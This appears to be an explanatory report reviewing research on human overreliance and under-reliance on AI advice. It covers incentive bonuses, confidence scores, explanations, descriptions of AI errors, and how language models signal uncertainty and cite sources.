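Suppose a correct answer is worth 6 pence more than a wrong one, and the effort of solving the problem costs the equivalent of 0.6 pence. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone then does best to accept advice that is right only 70% of the time. A bonus of λ/P<sub>H</sub>, here 0.75 pence, for solving the problem correctly would remove this distortion.

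They tested bonuses with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. The control group earned 6 pence per correct answer. The other two groups earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a bonus if they had chosen to classify the image themselves. One group's bonus was 3 pence on any image, and the other's was 6 pence but applied only to images where the AI had low confidence.

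| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted where people were better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Advice accepted where the AI was better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed, on average | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Holstein and colleagues found that both bonuses reduced overreliance but raised under-reliance. They measured reliance by whether people pressed the button to accept the advice, but some people chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. This explains how accuracy could rise on images where the AI was better even though fewer people openly accepted its advice. Accuracy on those images rose from 81% to 84% with the general bonus and to 87% with the targeted one.

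The targeted bonus improved overall accuracy by one percentage point. The paper reports this gain as highly significant, but a difference of 0.09 standard deviations between two groups of 60 could ordinarily arise easily by chance. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and reported higher mental load. Multiplying average accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus.

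## Telling users about AI confidence and errors

Pauses and bonuses can make people check advice more carefully, but they don't show which advice is wrong. Designers can also tell users how often the AI is right, what kinds of error it makes, how confident it is in a particular answer and why it gave that answer. Inkpen co-wrote an early set of recommendations on this, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), which gives designers 18 guidelines. The first two are to make clear what a system can do and how well it can do that, including how often it may make mistakes. The eleventh is to make clear why the system did what it did.

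To decide when to override an AI, a person needs information that distinguishes one recommendation from another. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy, say 80%, can help them judge whether to rely on it in general, but not which recommendations to override, because the figure is the same for all of them.

### What the Stall Catchers volunteers understood

Inkpen and colleagues did not tell the Stall Catchers volunteers about the AI's accuracy or tuning, to avoid biasing them. The volunteers could still have learned about its errors from the feedback they received, but few did. At the end, 72% did not know or were unsure what types of error the AI made, and 62% thought its errors were evenly split between flowing and stalled vessels. That was true of the balanced AI, but 21 of the 33 people who answered the question after working with one of the two skewed AIs also thought the errors were even.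 Of the other 12, nine identified the more common error and three picked the wrong one.

Knowing how the AI was tuned could have helped volunteers. In each set of 40 videos, the AI that over-reported stalls recommended "stalled" 28 times and was right 19 times (68%). It recommended "flowing" 12 times and was right 11 times (92%). If a volunteer with that group's average unaided skill disagrees with the AI, and their errors are unrelated, the AI is right 81% of the time when it recommends "flowing" but only 53% of the time when it recommends "stalled". The volunteer should therefore usually accept the AI's answer when it recommends "flowing", but recheck the video when it recommends "stalled".

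These figures depend on the mix of cases. The ordinary game has four flowing vessels for every stalled one, so a "stalled" recommendation from the same AI would be right only about 35% of the time. Few users could work this out from the true positive and true negative rates. A designer would do better to tell users how often each recommendation is right in the cases they see.

Although volunteers could benefit from complementary tuning without noticing it, Inkpen and colleagues propose showing users reliable tuning scores where they exist and developing interactive displays of when and how the AI fails. They also warn that an accurate mental model of what the AI can do and where it fails will not always improve decisions, because a person who knows that the AI is unreliable on a case must still solve the case. For people who cannot, they suggest other help, such as similar past examples or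 tools for exploring the data.

### Learning where an AI fails

Users can learn some patterns of AI error more easily than others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what users learn about an AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. A boundary is simple if a few features describe it, and consistent if those features cleanly separate errors from correct answers. For example, a medical model's boundary would be both simple and consistent if the model always failed on young patients with low blood pressure and never on anyone else.

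They asked online workers to check objects on a simulated assembly line with an AI called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that computed the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and using the button earned nothing. If c is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays when

4c − 16(1−c) > 0

which means c must be above 80%. Workers saw the result of each choice and gradually came closer to the best strategy. One worker's Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to reject the small red ones, later the blue ones, and made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds. Workers scored lower when two rules described Marvin's errors instead of one, and generally when the objects had more features. The analysis left out the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless answers, which may make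 the learning look easier than it was.

This helps explain the Stall Catchers result. The pattern in the AI's errors there depended on whether the vessel was really stalled, which was what the volunteers were trying to find out. But the assembly-line game also removes the difficulty that Inkpen and colleagues warn about, because overriding Marvin always produced the right answer.

Designers can describe an AI's failures instead of leaving users to discover them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested this in three experiments by telling people how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The descriptions could improve the human-AI team's performance, but had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI. The benefit depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could correct them. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026)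 notes that little research has compared error patterns to find which suit people best.

### When confidence helps

A confidence score comes with each answer, so users don't have to learn the pattern of the AI's errors. The score is calibrated if answers given at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. If both kinds of error do equal harm, a person should override the AI when their own chance of being right on a case is higher than the AI's calibrated confidence.

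An AI's confidence can be well calibrated without helping users decide when to rely on it. An AI that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its users learn only its overall accuracy. Suppose instead that it is right 95% of the time on half its cases and 65% of the time on the other half, and that its confidence shows which half a case belongs to. A person who is right 75% of the time on both halves can follow the AI when it is confident and decide alone when it is not. Their accuracy is then (95 + 75)/2 = 85%, better than either alone.

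That gain disappears if the AI reports 95% confidence on every case, because the person then has no reason to take over. It also disappears if the same cases are hard for both the AI and the person. If the person is right on only 60% of the AI's uncertain cases, taking over lowers accuracy from the AI's 80% to 77.5%. Inkpen and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which this kind of overlap limited the benefit of showing confidence.

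In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) directly compared several kinds of information. They asked 272 people to judge whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right on 32 of the 40, and participants saw the correct answer after each decision.

| What people saw | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% |
| Recommendation, and a statement that the AI was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
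| Recommendation and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Recommendation, overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy on similar individuals | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. They also scored slightly above the AI's 80% accuracy. Both groups had information that varied from case to case, and the participants were nearly as accurate as the AI, so they had a reasonable chance of correcting its mistakes.

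The experiment also shows that an AI's confidence can mislead people when it is misplaced. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI made four of its eight errors with low confidence and four with high confidence. Compared with people who saw only the recommendation, those who saw the confidence score were less likely to accept the low-confidence errors but more likely to accept the high-confidence ones. The same was true of people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar individuals. Behzad and colleagues suggest that seeing this accuracy helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than seeing confidence did. The difference was not statistically significant, and the decisions of the group that saw it were a point less accurate.

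### Why explanations can mislead

Several earlier experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out that in almost all of these experiments, the AI alone would have done better than people using it. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

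With an AI that good, an explanation can raise accuracy without making people any more selective. Let p be the AI's accuracy on a task with two answers. If an explanation raises acceptance of correct advice by Δa and of wrong advice by Δb, the team's accuracy changes by

pΔa − (1−p)Δb

When an AI is right 87% of the time, a team's decisions can improve even if its acceptance of wrong advice rises by more than six times as much as its acceptance of correct advice. Better decisions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps people recognise the AI's errors.

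To test this, the researchers matched the AI's accuracy to that of people. They gave 1,626 participants beer reviews, book reviews or law-school reasoning questions. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in every condition, but explanations did not improve team performance significantly more than showing only the AI's confidence. People accepted more of the AI's advice when it came with an explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong.

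Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the alternative answer when the AI was unsure, but this again brought no significant gain over other explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason had more success choosing explanations based on the user's trust instead of the AI's confidence. The result complicates the guideline Inkpen co-wrote to make clear why a system did what it did, because following it can increase overreliance.

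### How language models express uncertainty

Microsoft has since applied the same ideas to generative AI. Mihaela Vorvoreanu, another co-author of the guidelines, wrote a 2022 review of research on overreliance with Samir Passi. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, a Microsoft talk, Vorvoreanu explains that the review covered the causes and consequences of overreliance and possible remedies, many of which can backfire. Inkpen did not co-author this review or the later reports in the series.

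Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, reviewed about 50 papers. Like Inkpen and colleagues, they question whether simple acceptance or rejection suits generated text, because such text may be partly right. They favour judging reliance by what a user could reasonably expect, so following a highly accurate AI counts as appropriate even when it is wrong. This makes it even more important for users to have an accurate idea of the AI's abilities.

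In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) derived three design goals from obstacles they had seen in several studies. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for product teams, lists them: to give users a realistic mental model, to signal when an answer needs checking, and to make checking easy. The guide bases the first goal on the three guidelines described above. The other two go further, because a user can know that an AI makes mistakes and still not notice when to look for one.

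A language model can express doubt in words, and its wording strongly affects how often people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Even "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" lowered reliance to 4%, although an answer can be well worth accepting without being certain. A model that hedged on most of its correct answers would cause a lot of under-reliance.

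In their review, Passi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced overreliance without eliminating it. It also improved accuracy, though people took longer and had less confidence in the system. Such wording helps only if it appears on answers that warrant doubt, and the review found that models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were correct. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, add that models often state invented facts as fluently as true ones.

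A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. The less often it guesses when it does not know, the more reason a user has to trust the answers it gives. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, and all their guesses are wrong. If the first guesses on half of the remaining 40, it gives 20 wrong answers, which is 25% of all its answers. If the second guesses on 5% of them, it gives two wrong answers, or about 3% of its total.

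AI tools can also highlight the words most in doubt. Passi and colleagues describe a study in which programmers gained nothing from highlights on the parts of a suggestion to which the model had assigned the lowest probability, but worked faster when the highlights marked the parts most likely to need editing. An improbable word is not necessarily a mistake, so the first kind of highlight didn't reliably show programmers where to make changes.

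### Making answers easier to check

Asking a language model follow-up questions may do little to expose its errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a small study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with suggested prompts such as "Explain step by step". They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. Checking sources seemed more useful. In 11 cases, participants reached the right answer even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those they had checked sources.

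The researchers then gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with prepared answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, much as in the 2021 experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Links to sources made people more likely to accept correct answers, though by less than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones.

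People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In the smaller study, for example, one ChatGPT explanation included the claims that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each had hosted twice. The evidence on contradictions is weaker than the evidence on sources. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers did not add them at random, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

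Sources and contradictions help with the problem that Inkpen and colleagues raised, because a person who cannot solve a task may still be able to check an answer. Passi and colleagues give the example of an AI that is asked whether a maze has a way through. If it draws the path, the user can check the answer without solving the maze. But this works only for a "yes", since there is no path to draw when the answer is "no". Similarly, an AI in Stall Catchers could mark where it had detected a stall, but it would have no single spot to mark in a flowing vessel.

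Even good sources help only if people open them, and Vorvoreanu reports from Microsoft's internal research that people are generally not inclined to verify AI output. She suggests that citations may discourage them further by making an answer look as rigorous as a research paper. Users are also commonly warned that AI content "might be incorrect", but not that it may be incomplete. A user who checks every source in an answer can still miss something important that the answer left out.
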